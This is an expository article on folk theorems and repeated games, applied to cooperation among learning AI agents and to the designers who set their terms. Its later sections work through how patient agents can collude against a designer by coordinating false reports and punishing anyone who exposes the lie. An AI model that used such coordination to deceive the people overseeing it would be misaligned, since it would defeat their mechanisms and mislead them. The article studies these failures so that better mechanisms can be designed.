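# Folk theorems and cooperation among learning AI agents: discount factors and known preferences

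## What is a repeated game, and what can a designer want from it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. A repeated game models such a situation when the same participants face the same choices round after round, and each can base its behaviour on what the others did before. Economists have used repeated games to study rival firms, farmers who share a pasture, and arms control. Researchers now apply the same theory to computer programs that learn by trial and error, since these also tend to meet the same counterparts many times.

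The best-known results about repeated games are the folk theorems. Roughly, agents who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than punishment would. Some of these outcomes are impossible in a single meeting. A designer is whoever sets the terms on which the agents meet, such as a regulator or an engineer who connects several AI systems. The folk theorems are good news for a designer, but only to a limited extent, because many of the outcomes that agents can sustain are bad.

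### The stage game

To specify a game, Axelrod (2000) explains, one has to name the players, their choices, the outcomes that those choices jointly determine, and the payoffs that each player attaches to the outcomes. The one-round game that agents play over and over is the stage game. The example here is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents, Row and Column, choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

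| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers are conventionally called the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses the same values in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

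Payoffs stand for everything an agent cares about. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) that if the payoff table listed only money, a rational player might well cooperate out of concern for the other's income. A designer who counts only money may therefore be analyzing the wrong game.

Row earns more by defecting whatever Column does, getting 5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each agent, in which each strategy is optimal against the others. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

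An outcome is efficient when no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is the stage game's only equilibrium, and it is inefficient because both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are efficient, including the two in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so efficiency is a weak requirement and has little to do with fairness.

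### Histories, strategies and the discount factor

In a repeated game, agents can react to what happened in earlier rounds. A history is the record of what everyone has done so far, and a strategy is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history, including histories the agent doesn't expect to see. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible results, so there are 4 histories after one round and 16 after two. A strategy for three rounds must therefore specify 21 actions (1 + 4 + 16), which gives each agent about two million possible strategies, but the famous ones can be described briefly. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever.

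Comparing strategies requires adding up payoffs that arrive at different times. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next round relative to this one. A payoff two rounds away gets weight δ², one three rounds away gets δ³, and so on. Reinforcement learning researchers write γ for the same quantity.

We can read δ as patience or as the probability that there will be a next round. Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), stresses that the discount rate is personal and subjective, and that the interest a bank pays is only part of it. (A low discount rate means a high δ.) On the second reading, if the game continues after each round with probability 0.9, a third round takes place with probability 0.81, so even an agent with no impatience should give that round's payoff a weight of 0.81. Such a game lasts 1/(1−δ) = 10 rounds on average.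 Axelrod and Hamilton's *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) takes a similar approach, assuming that pairs of organisms interact on a probabilistic basis. Its organisms include bacteria, for which talk of patience would make little sense. When both readings apply, we multiply the two values, so an agent that weights the next round at 0.95 and expects it to happen with probability 0.8 behaves as if δ were 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

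A discounted sum grows with δ and is awkward to set beside the payoffs in the table, so theorists rescale it. If an agent earns g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, its average discounted payoff is

(1 − δ) × (g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …).

The weights now add up to 1, so an agent that earns 3 in every round has an average payoff of 3. Suppose instead that Row defects once against a cooperating partner, accepts one round of retaliation, and then returns to cooperation for good. Its payoffs are 5, 0, 3, 3, 3 and so on. With δ = 0.9, the first round has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and all the remaining rounds together 0.81, which gives 0.5 + 0 + 2.43 = 2.93. That is slightly worse than steady cooperation, so a patient agent would not defect. With δ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the same payoffs average 3.25, so an impatient agent would defect.

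### Equilibrium when threats have to be credible

The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over to the repeated game: no agent can raise its average discounted payoff by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. But this definition allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. For example, two agents who both play tit-for-tat with δ = 0.9 are in a Nash equilibrium, because Garrido-Merchán works through the possible deviations on these payoffs and finds none that is profitable when agents are this patient. If Column defects once by accident, tit-for-tat has Row retaliate in the next round while Column, copying Row's last move, goes back to cooperating. The two then swap moves every round, and Row earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted average of about 2.63. If Row ignored the defection instead, both would cooperate from then on and Row would average 3, so Row does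 better by not retaliating.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring that no agent can gain by deviating after *any* history, including histories that would never occur if every agent followed its strategy. Tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9 does not meet this requirement. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats, but it still allows the bad equilibrium in which both agents always defect, whatever the value of δ, because an agent whose partner will defect regardless can do no better than defect too.

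### Feasible payoffs and the minmax payoff

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mix of the four outcomes yields it. An equal mix of (5, 0) and (3, 3), for instance, gives (4, 1.5). Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, let the agents mix using a random device that everyone can see, such as a public coin. Without one, agents can come close by alternating between outcomes. On a graph, the feasible pairs fill the four-sided figure with corners (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). The pair (4, 4) lies outside it. The efficient pairs form the outer edge, which runs from (5, 0) through (3, 3) to (0, 5).

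No agent has to accept less than it can secure by itself, even if that payoff is feasible. An agent's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row's best reply is to defect, which earns 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Column minimizes this by choosing q = 0, so Row's minmax payoff is 1. Payoffs are individually rational when they give every agent more than its minmax payoff, here more than 1.

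A large region of payoff pairs satisfies both conditions. Garrido-Merchán calculates that if one agent receives 1.01, the other can receive up to 4.327. Both this unequal division and (3, 3) are efficient, and agents who are patient enough can sustain either.

### Where the folk theorem got its name

That last claim is an instance of the folk theorem: for sufficiently patient agents, every feasible and individually rational payoff is an equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game. Several game theorists suspected something of the kind in the 1950s. Aumann told Hart (2006), in *An interview with Robert Aumann*, that he named the theorem in a survey in the seventies because its authorship was unclear, "like folk music, folk songs". He had known the result in the late fifties but thought it too easy to matter, and in 1959 he published a deeper theorem about deviations by whole groups.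 That early work measured payoffs by long-run averages, without discounting, so a gain in any single round counted for nothing. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that agents who discount the future little enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. (A supergame is an infinitely repeated game.) His agents answer a deviation by playing that stage-game equilibrium forever, which is a credible threat because no agent gains by deviating from it. Friedman claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin observe that they are also subgame-perfect. His result covers fewer outcomes than the folk theorem in some games, because the others can push an agent's payoff below what it gets in any stage-game equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the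 example of firms that flood a market to punish a rival. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this limitation doesn't arise, because the lowest payoff that the other agent can force on an agent equals its stage-game equilibrium payoff of 1.

### What a designer controls and what it may not know

A designer can change the game, most directly through payments. Suppose the designer fines every defection 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, and mutual defection gives each agent −1.5. Cooperation is then the best choice whatever the other agent does, even in a single round.

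A designer can also encourage cooperation by changing what agents expect from future rounds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists conditions that make cooperation harder to sustain: many players, infrequent meetings, a high probability that the relationship will end for outside reasons, a short horizon, and delays in seeing what others did. A designer can often ease these conditions, for example by publishing records of past conduct sooner or matching the same agents more often. Another option is to exclude agents that deviate. If an excluded agent earns 0, it loses 3 a round, compared with 2 if its partner responds only by defecting.

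Fudenberg and Maskin note that when the last round is fixed and known, the only equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is defection in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both agents defect there. Nothing they do in the round before can then change what follows, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A designer that announces the closing date may therefore destroy the cooperation it wanted. Conversely, Thomas Schelling suggested that parties facing one large bargain can create future dealings by dividing it into consecutive parts.

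All of this is easier when the designer has full information. The fine of 2.5 works because the temptation is 5. If the temptation were 6, defecting against a cooperator would net 3.5 and again beat cooperating, and the stage game would have two equilibria in which one agent exploits the other. The designer may also not know the agents' discount factors, and so cannot tell how much the prospect of future losses deters defection. If the agents are learning programs, it may not know their learning rules, which determine how they change their behaviour in response to what they earn.

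When preferences are uncertain, the designer has to state its goal for each possible state of the agents' preferences. A social choice function is the rule that names the outcome it wants in each state. Suppose the temptation payoff is either 5 or 8, and the designer wants the efficient outcome that treats both agents alike. If the payoff is 5, the function assigns mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3, because taking turns exploiting one another would average only about 2.5. If it is 8, the function assigns taking turns, which averages about 4 for patient agents. The designer knows the function but not the state, which it has to learn from agents who may have reasons to mislead it.

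### Existence, uniqueness and learning

"Can these agents cooperate?" can stand for three questions. The first is whether an efficient equilibrium exists. In the running example, one exists whenever δ is at least 1/2, with both agents playing grim trigger. The folk theorems answer this first question.

A designer may instead ask whether *all* equilibria are efficient. In the running example they are not, however patient the agents are, because permanent defection is always an equilibrium too. Rules achieve full implementation when every equilibrium under them gives the outcome the designer wants. To achieve this, the designer may have to change the rules from round to round in response to what has happened, following a plan called a regime.

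A designer may instead ask whether agents that start without a strategy and learn from experience will reach an efficient outcome. Equilibrium theory alone cannot answer this. Garrido-Merchán argues that saying two programs "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma conveys almost nothing, since it excludes only payoffs below the minmax or outside the feasible region, and that any finding of cooperation is a finding about the learning rule and the program's architecture. This seems right for patient agents. For example, a program that cannot condition on the past can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough to play grim trigger.

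Learners may also never settle at an equilibrium, so a designer that has removed every bad equilibrium still cannot be sure of the result. They can also do well without being in equilibrium. If two programs always cooperate because neither has ever tried defecting, they earn 3 each, but the first to defect will learn that it can earn 5.

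## How does a threat of punishment sustain cooperation, and how patient must agents be?

In the running example, an agent that defects against a cooperating partner earns 5 instead of 3. A threat of punishment deters it only if the payoffs it would lose later, discounted to the present, add up to at least the 2 it gains now. How patient the agents must be therefore depends on how much a defector gains, how much it loses in each round of punishment, and how long the punishment lasts.

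### The grim-trigger threshold

Suppose both agents play grim trigger. If Row keeps cooperating, it earns R = 3 in every round, so its average discounted payoff is 3. If Row defects, it earns T = 5 once. Column then defects in every later round, and Row can do no better than defect too, which earns P = 1 each time. The current round has weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together have weight δ, so Row has no reason to defect when

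R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Row gains nothing by waiting to defect until a later round, because it would face the same comparison there. Defecting averages 3.4 when δ = 0.4, which is more than cooperating earns, but only 2.6 when δ = 0.6, which is less. Garrido-Merchán warns experimenters that a study that finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured this threshold and shown nothing about the learning algorithm. If δ is the chance of another round, the threshold is met when the relationship lasts only two rounds on average.

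The threat is credible because each agent's best reply to permanent defection is to defect. No threat can be harsher, because permanent defection already holds an agent to its minmax payoff of 1. So if the discount factor is below 1/2, no equilibrium has both agents cooperating in every round.

The threshold of 1/2 is for steady mutual cooperation, and a less ambitious arrangement can survive at lower values. Suppose the agents take turns exploiting each other, and both defect forever if anyone skips a turn. The agent whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 instead of the 1 it would earn by defecting, but it gets 5 in the next round. Its average payoff from then on is 5δ/(1 + δ), which is at least 1 whenever δ is at least 1/4.

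### Shorter punishments need more patience

Under grim trigger a single defection ends cooperation for good, even if it was a mistake or if the other agent only misread what happened. A more forgiving rule has both agents defect for n rounds and then start cooperating again. The defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in each of the next n rounds, so the rule deters it when

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

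In the running example, T − R and R − P both equal 2, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ δ + δ² + … + δⁿ. One round of mutual defection is never enough, because δ is less than 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if δ is at least about 0.54. As n grows, the threshold falls towards 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger.

Tit-for-tat also punishes for only one round, but it can deter defection. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gets the sucker's payoff of 0 in the next round, so it loses 3 rather than the 2 it would lose from a round of mutual defection. Defecting gains it 2 at first, so tit-for-tat deters it when 2 ≤ 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. Garrido-Merchán derives the same threshold from an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating, whose discounted average payoff is 5/(1 + δ).

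| Response to a defection | Loss to the defector | Lowest δ that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect for one round | 2, once | none |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, once | 0.67 |
| Both defect for two rounds | 2, twice | 0.62 |
| Both defect for three rounds | 2, three times | 0.54 |
| Grim trigger | 2 in every later round | 0.50 |

When δ is above 2/3, however, tit-for-tat's threat is not credible, because retaliating starts an alternation that averages 5/(1 + δ), less than the 3 an agent gets by letting the defection pass. The patience that keeps an agent from defecting first therefore also makes it less willing to punish. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result of this kind by Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988). If strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma respond only to the other agent's moves and remain in equilibrium when δ shifts slightly,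 the agents defect throughout.

The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. If mutual defection paid 2 instead of 1, grim trigger would need δ ≥ 2/3. A punishment of three rounds of mutual defection would need δ of about 0.81, and two rounds would not deter even the most patient agent. An engineer who knows only that two programs have δ = 0.6 therefore can't tell whether they are patient enough to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least, the exact value of δ doesn't matter once it is clearly above the threshold, as Cavounidis and colleagues point out.

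All these punishments work only if the defector stays. A defector that can leave and find a partner that knows nothing of its past can defect on each new partner and earn 5 in every round. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) analyzes a remedy in which every new pair goes through some rounds with low payoffs before cooperation begins. In the running example, two opening rounds of mutual defection are enough, with the same threshold of 0.62 as the two-round punishment, because a defector that leaves has to go through them again with its next partner. Honest pairs go through these rounds too, so with δ = 0.9, a new pair averages 2.62 over its whole relationship instead of 3.

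### Friedman's theorem

Grim trigger is a special case of the strategy in Friedman's theorem, in which agents respond to any deviation by playing a stage-game equilibrium forever. Let yᵢ be agent i's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and let v be any feasible list of payoffs with vᵢ > yᵢ for every agent i. Then, for every δ above some threshold below 1, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each agent i's average payoff is vᵢ.

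When producing v takes the same actions in every round, the grim-trigger calculation carries over. If bᵢ is the most agent i can earn in one round by deviating, it stays in line when

δ ≥ (bᵢ − vᵢ)/(bᵢ − yᵢ).

The agent with the highest threshold determines how patient everyone has to be, and that is usually the agent with the least to lose. For example, agents can reach a lopsided division, in which Row averages 1.01 and Column about 4.33, by using a public coin that selects mutual cooperation about a third of the time and otherwise lets Column exploit Row. Row can gain 2 by defecting in a round of mutual cooperation, and permanent defection afterwards lowers its average payoff by only 0.01 a round. Row therefore cooperates only if 0.01δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), which means δ of at least 0.995, or a relationship of about 200 rounds on average. The theorem covers both this division and the equal one,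 but this one is much more fragile, since the equal division needed only two rounds on average.

### Why punishers may need a reason to punish

Fudenberg and Maskin extended Friedman's result to outcomes that are merely better than the minmax payoffs. The difficulty is that holding an agent to its minmax payoff can be expensive for whoever has to do it. They illustrate this with a game in which each agent has two actions, here X and Y:

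| | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays X** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Row plays Y** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

X is the better action whatever the other agent does, so in a single meeting both play X and get 1. Column can hold Row to 0, Row's minmax payoff, by playing Y, but Column then gets −2.

Suppose the agents are to average 0.5 each, using a public coin that tells both to play X three-quarters of the time and both to play Y otherwise. They could get 1 each, but a full folk theorem has to cover this lower payoff too. When the coin selects Y, Row gains 1 by playing X instead. Column could punish this by playing Y for a while, but Column would then suffer more than Row. Column would therefore need the threat of a longer punishment for failing to punish, and Row, who would have to carry out that longer punishment, would need the threat of one longer still.

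Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, showed that such an escalating series of punishments works when agents don't discount future rounds. With discounting, it fails because distant rounds carry little weight, so a very long punishment is not much worse than a long one.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two agents, both play their punishing actions at once for a fixed number of rounds, and the punishment restarts if either agent deviates. With δ = 0.9, one round is enough in this game. An agent that accepts the −1 and then returns to the average of 0.5 gets 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. If it plays X to avoid the loss, it gets 0 now and faces the punishment in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315. Since this is less than 0.35, it accepts the punishment. By the same comparison, it also plays Y when the coin calls for it.

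### Three or more agents

With three agents, it may be impossible to punish all of them at once, because the actions that hold one agent down may help another. Sometimes other methods fail too, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, where three agents each choose between two actions. Each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two agents can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so if a folk theorem held, the agents could sustain any average payoff above 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4, however patient they are.

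However the three agents randomize, at least two of them each choose the same action with probability 1/2 or more. The third agent can choose that action too and get at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 this round. Let a be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium gives. An agent that makes this move gets at least (1 − δ)/4 now plus δa from later play. In equilibrium the move can't be profitable, so a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, which gives a ≥ 1/4. The agents can't threaten anyone with less than 1/4, because whatever hurts the offender hurts the punishers equally, and nobody can compensate the punishers without also compensating the offender. The same problem arises in a team of programs with a single shared reward.

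Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases by requiring full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are agents. With three agents, the set must be a solid body, whereas in the matching game it is only a line. A solid body extends in every direction, so one agent's payoff can be raised slightly without changing another's.

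Their theorem assumes that all agents observe all past actions and can use a public random device, and that either there are only two agents or full dimensionality holds. Under these conditions, for every feasible and individually rational list of payoffs v, there is a threshold below 1 such that, whenever δ exceeds it, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents exactly v on average.

With three or more agents, the equilibrium works as follows:

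1. All agents play the actions that produce v.
2. If one agent deviates, the others hold it to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Afterwards, all agents move permanently to a new arrangement. It gives the deviator somewhat less than it had under v, and it gives each punisher a small bonus on top of what that punisher would have got if it had been the deviator.
4. If anyone deviates during step 2 or step 3, step 2 begins again with that agent as the target.

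An agent that deviates from step 1 gains for one round, then loses for long enough to wipe out the gain, and ends up with a permanently lower payoff. The target of a punishment can't gain by resisting, because it is already responding as well as it can, and any further deviation only delays the end of its punishment. A punisher may lose heavily during step 2, but if it stops punishing, it gives up its bonus in every later round. Suppose a punisher loses 2 a round for three rounds and the bonus is 0.1 a round. Counting only the bonus, the punisher continues if δ is at least about 0.984. A smaller bonus would require more patience, so the theorem may require a δ extremely close to 1 in games where punishers lose a lot and can be given only a small reward.

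Later work weakened this condition. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, reports that the theorem holds if no two agents have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that are rescaled versions of each other. For games where some agents have equivalent payoffs, Wen (1994) proved a version with a higher floor. Each agent's floor is the best payoff that any member of its equivalent-payoff group can guarantee. In the matching game, this floor is 1/4.

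### When everyone knows the last round

The argument that cooperation unravels before a known last round relies on the stage game having only one equilibrium, so that play in the last round can't depend on what happened before. With a second equilibrium, it can. Suppose each agent in the running example can also walk away for a round, which gives both agents 0. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium and gives each agent 1. Both walking away is now an equilibrium too, since an agent whose partner has walked away gets 0 whatever it does. The agents can cooperate until the last three rounds and then defect in those, with the understanding that if anyone deviates, both will walk away in every remaining round. Mutual defection, the punishment under grim trigger, is here the reward for having cooperated. Ignoring discounting, an agent that defects early gains at most 2 and loses at least 3. Over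 100 rounds, each agent averages 2.94 per round if neither deviates.

Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, agents can come as close as they like to any feasible and individually rational payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the game is long enough. According to Smith, these conditions are that the game satisfies the requirements of the infinite-horizon theorem and that every agent has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. The final phase, in which the agents reward good behaviour or punish bad, has a fixed length, so it hardly affects the average payoff in a long game.

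Smith found that the second condition is stronger than necessary. In his example, only one of three agents, agent 3, has two different equilibrium payoffs when the game is played once. The others can use these payoffs to reward agent 3 for playing an otherwise unattractive action shortly before the end. That action changes the game between agents 1 and 2 so that agent 2 gets a different equilibrium payoff. The others can therefore influence agent 2 as well, and through agent 2, agent 1. This requires a long enough game, because agent 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and agent 1 only if it lasts at least 19.

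If no such chain reaches an agent, that agent gets its single stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever the game's length and the discount factor. This is true of both agents in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so a million rounds with a known end sustain no more cooperation than two. A small doubt about the other agent's payoffs can restore cooperation.

### The theorem supports bad outcomes too

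Folk theorems are often criticised for allowing too many outcomes. Cavounidis and colleagues note that, with discounting, theorists typically cannot rule out any combination of actions, so they can say little about behaviour. Repetition can also make agents worse off. In the game with actions X and Y, two agents that meet once get 1 each. If they meet indefinitely and are patient, they can be stuck at an average of 0.5, because each expects to be punished if it does not do damage when the coin requires it.

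Bad equilibria can sustain good ones by serving as punishments. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, observe that theorists are interested in bad equilibria mainly for this reason, and that most applications focus on the good ones. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger's threat of permanent defection is credible only because permanent defection is itself an equilibrium.

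Bad equilibria are useful as threats, but that doesn't explain why agents should avoid them. The usual answer is that agents can talk beforehand and will agree on an efficient equilibrium. This is plausible for firms or governments, but less so for programs that start playing without having communicated. Even when agents do talk, a designer has no guarantee, because they could still end up in the bad equilibrium. Talking also creates a new problem, since agents that can negotiate before the game can presumably negotiate during it.

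### Agents may talk their way out of a punishment

Suppose Column defects against Row, which plays grim trigger. Both then earn an average of 1 for the rest of the game. Column could propose that they drop the punishment and go back to earning 3 each, and Row would gain by agreeing. But if Column can foresee this, the threat no longer deters it from defecting. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out punishments that both agents would gain by abandoning together, because it requires only that neither would gain by abandoning them alone.

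Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stricter requirement for two-agent games. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its possible continuations is better for both agents than another. Grim trigger fails this test because both agents are better off continuing with 3 each than with 1 each.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes the stricter test with a different punishment. After a defection, the offender must cooperate while the other agent defects, and then both return to cooperating. The punisher gets 5 instead of 3 in a punishment round, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. In the running example, one round of punishment deters defection when δ is at least 2/3. With δ = 0.9, the offender averages 2.7 from the start of the punishment and the punisher averages 3.2.

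The offender must be willing to carry out the penance, which limits how harsh it can be. An offender that refuses by defecting gets 1 instead of 0, and its penance starts again. Two rounds of penance lower the threshold to about 0.58, but three raise it to about 0.69, because less patient offenders would rather keep refusing. Farrell and Maskin show that, for patient enough agents, such punishments can sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

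In other games, renegotiation rules out many outcomes. Farrell and Maskin examine two firms that could share a monopoly profit. Without renegotiation, patient firms can sustain any division that leaves both with some profit. With renegotiation, each firm must get more than a ninth of the total if they compete by choosing quantities, and almost a third if they compete by setting prices. A firm with a smaller share would have too little to lose, and the other firm could not punish it without giving up too much of its own profit.

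Renegotiation can even remove every benefit of repetition. In a version of stone-scissors-paper where a win pays 1 and a loss or tie pays 0, the agents could take turns winning and average about 1/2 each. But whatever the punisher does, the offender can secure at least as much as the punisher earns, so no punishment hurts only the offender. The only weakly renegotiation-proof outcome is the stage-game equilibrium, which pays each agent 1/3 on average. For almost all other choices of payoffs, however, Farrell and Maskin report that patient agents have at least one efficient equilibrium that passes their test for renegotiation-proofness.

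Renegotiation is more likely to undermine cooperation when agents know which round is last. In the example where agents can walk away, both prefer mutual defection to carrying out the punishment, so they would agree to skip it, and cooperation would unravel after all. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) found that as finitely repeated games get longer, the payoffs that survive renegotiation either shrink to a single point or all lie on the efficient frontier.

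## Can a designer make every equilibrium efficient?

Permanent defection, the bad equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, passes Farrell and Maskin's test for renegotiation because all its continuations are equally bad, so the agents have no better one to switch to. A designer who wants to exclude such equilibria has to change the rules under which the agents interact. Implementation theory studies which goals a designer can reach by changing the rules without being able to observe the agents' preferences.

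A mechanism sets the rules for one round by specifying which messages the agents can send and which outcome the designer carries out after each combination of messages. For example, three programs might send requests to a controller that divides computing time among them. All the agents know the current state of preferences. Full implementation requires every Nash equilibrium of the mechanism to give the right outcome for that state.

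### Maskin monotonicity

Let f be the social choice function, and suppose the true state is φ but all agents behave as they would in state θ. The designer then carries out f(θ). If f(φ) is a different outcome, at least one agent must gain by breaking ranks, or the lie will be an equilibrium. But the same move must not tempt that agent when the state really is θ, because then honest behaviour would not be an equilibrium. So there has to be some agent i and some outcome x with

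uᵢ(f(θ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(x, θ) and uᵢ(f(θ), φ) < uᵢ(x, φ),

where uᵢ(x, θ) is agent i's payoff from x in state θ. A function that meets this requirement for every pair of states with different outcomes is Maskin monotonic, after the economist Eric Maskin. He proved that no mechanism can fully implement a function without this property in a single meeting. With three or more agents, the property is also sufficient if the function has no veto power, which means that it always chooses an outcome that all agents but one like best.

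In Maskin's mechanism, each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number. If all of them name the same state θ, the outcome f(θ) and the number 0, the designer carries out f(θ). If only one agent dissents, it gets the outcome it named, unless it would prefer that outcome to f(θ) in state θ, in which case the designer still carries out f(θ). In all other cases, the agent with the highest number gets the outcome it named.

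### Why the same mechanism fails when agents meet repeatedly

Lee and Sabourian (2011), in *Efficient Repeated Implementation*, studied agents who meet indefinitely and whose preferences change at random from round to round. Their example has three agents, three outcomes and two states. Each cell lists the payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3, and bold type marks the outcome that the designer wants:

| | State θ | State φ |
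|---|---|---|
| **Outcome a** | **4, 2, 2** | 3, 1, 2 |
| **Outcome b** | 0, 3, 3 | **0, 4, 4** |
| **Outcome c** | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 2, 3 |

This function is efficient and Maskin monotonic, and it satisfies no veto power, so Maskin's mechanism works in a single meeting. For example, if the agents claimed φ when the state was θ, agent 3 would ask for c and get 4 instead of 3. It would not ask for c if the state were φ, because it would get 3 instead of 4.

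Suppose the designer uses this mechanism in every round and the two states are equally likely. Honest reports give the agents average payoffs of 2, 3 and 3. Agents 2 and 3 would each average 3.5 if the outcome were always b. The agents can get b every time by all claiming φ in every round and agreeing to report honestly forever if agent 3 deviates. Agent 2 has no reason to deviate, since b is its favourite outcome in both states. Agent 1 gets 0 and would much prefer a, but it gains nothing by being the only one to ask for it, because the designer refuses a lone dissenter anything that would be better for it than b in the reported state.

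That leaves agent 3, which can still ask for c when the state is θ. It would gain 1 in that round and lose 0.5 in every later round, so it goes along with the lie if

(1 − δ) × 1 ≤ δ × 0.5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

The threat of a return to honest reporting, which is what the designer wants, keeps a patient agent 3 from exposing the lie. An impatient agent 3 would expose it, so patience helps the agents collude against the designer just as it helps them cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

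Lee and Sabourian trace the problem to the minmax payoffs. By claiming φ, agents 2 and 3 can hold agent 1's payoff to 0, below the 2 it gets under honest reporting. The folk theorem then gives patient agents a wide range of equilibria, most of which the designer doesn't want.

### When every agent gains from a lie

In this example, agent 1 loses 2 a round from the collusion, so it may have a reason to help the designer stop it. If a lie benefits everyone, no agent has such a reason. Lee and Sabourian prove that if some mix of the outcomes f uses would give every agent strictly more on average than f does, then no regime can implement f when agents are patient enough, meaning that δ exceeds some threshold below 1. This holds even if the designer only needs f to be implemented from some later round on.

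The result is strong because a regime gives the designer a lot of freedom. An auctioneer, for instance, could exclude bidders who have colluded. Yet in any regime that has an equilibrium with the right outcomes, the agents can play that equilibrium as though the states were different. They choose the pretended states so that everyone does better, and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. An agent that deviates gains at most a limited amount once and loses its share of the improvement in every later round. The agents can use only outcomes that f uses, since those are the ones the designer carries out when reports agree. A designer who wants the same outcome in every state can therefore impose it, even if it is very bad for the agents.

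Mezzetti and Renou (2017), in *Repeated Nash implementation*, illustrate the problem with a team that can collude against its employer. In each round, one of two tasks is useful, and only the two agents know which. The employer pays each agent a wage of 1. Doing the useful task together costs each agent 1, so honest agents are left with 0. The useless task costs nothing, so agents who both name the wrong task keep 1 each.

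In a single round the employer can prevent this by paying both agents 2 whenever their reports differ and sending each to the task that the other named. The liar then has to do the useful task alone, which costs 3, and ends up with −1. The honest agent gets 2 for doing nothing useful. These rules create a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means lying to the employer:

| | Other agent lies | Other agent is honest |
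|---|---|---|
| **Agent lies** | 1 | −1 |
| **Agent is honest** | 2 | 0 |

Honesty is the better choice whatever the other agent does. But if the employer repeats these rules indefinitely, grim trigger sustains the lie when 1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), that is, when δ is at least 1/2.

### A regime that gives each agent a way out

When the agents cannot all gain from a lie, the designer can use the one that loses. With three or more agents, Lee and Sabourian's regime asks each agent in every round to announce a state and a whole number, zero or higher. The designer carries out the outcome for the announced state if at least all but one of the agents agree on it, and a fixed outcome otherwise. The numbers affect only what happens afterwards:

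- If all agents announce zero, they face the same mechanism in the next round.
- If exactly one agent announces a positive number, the designer stops asking for reports and follows a fixed schedule that gives this agent exactly its target payoff, meaning its average payoff under f.
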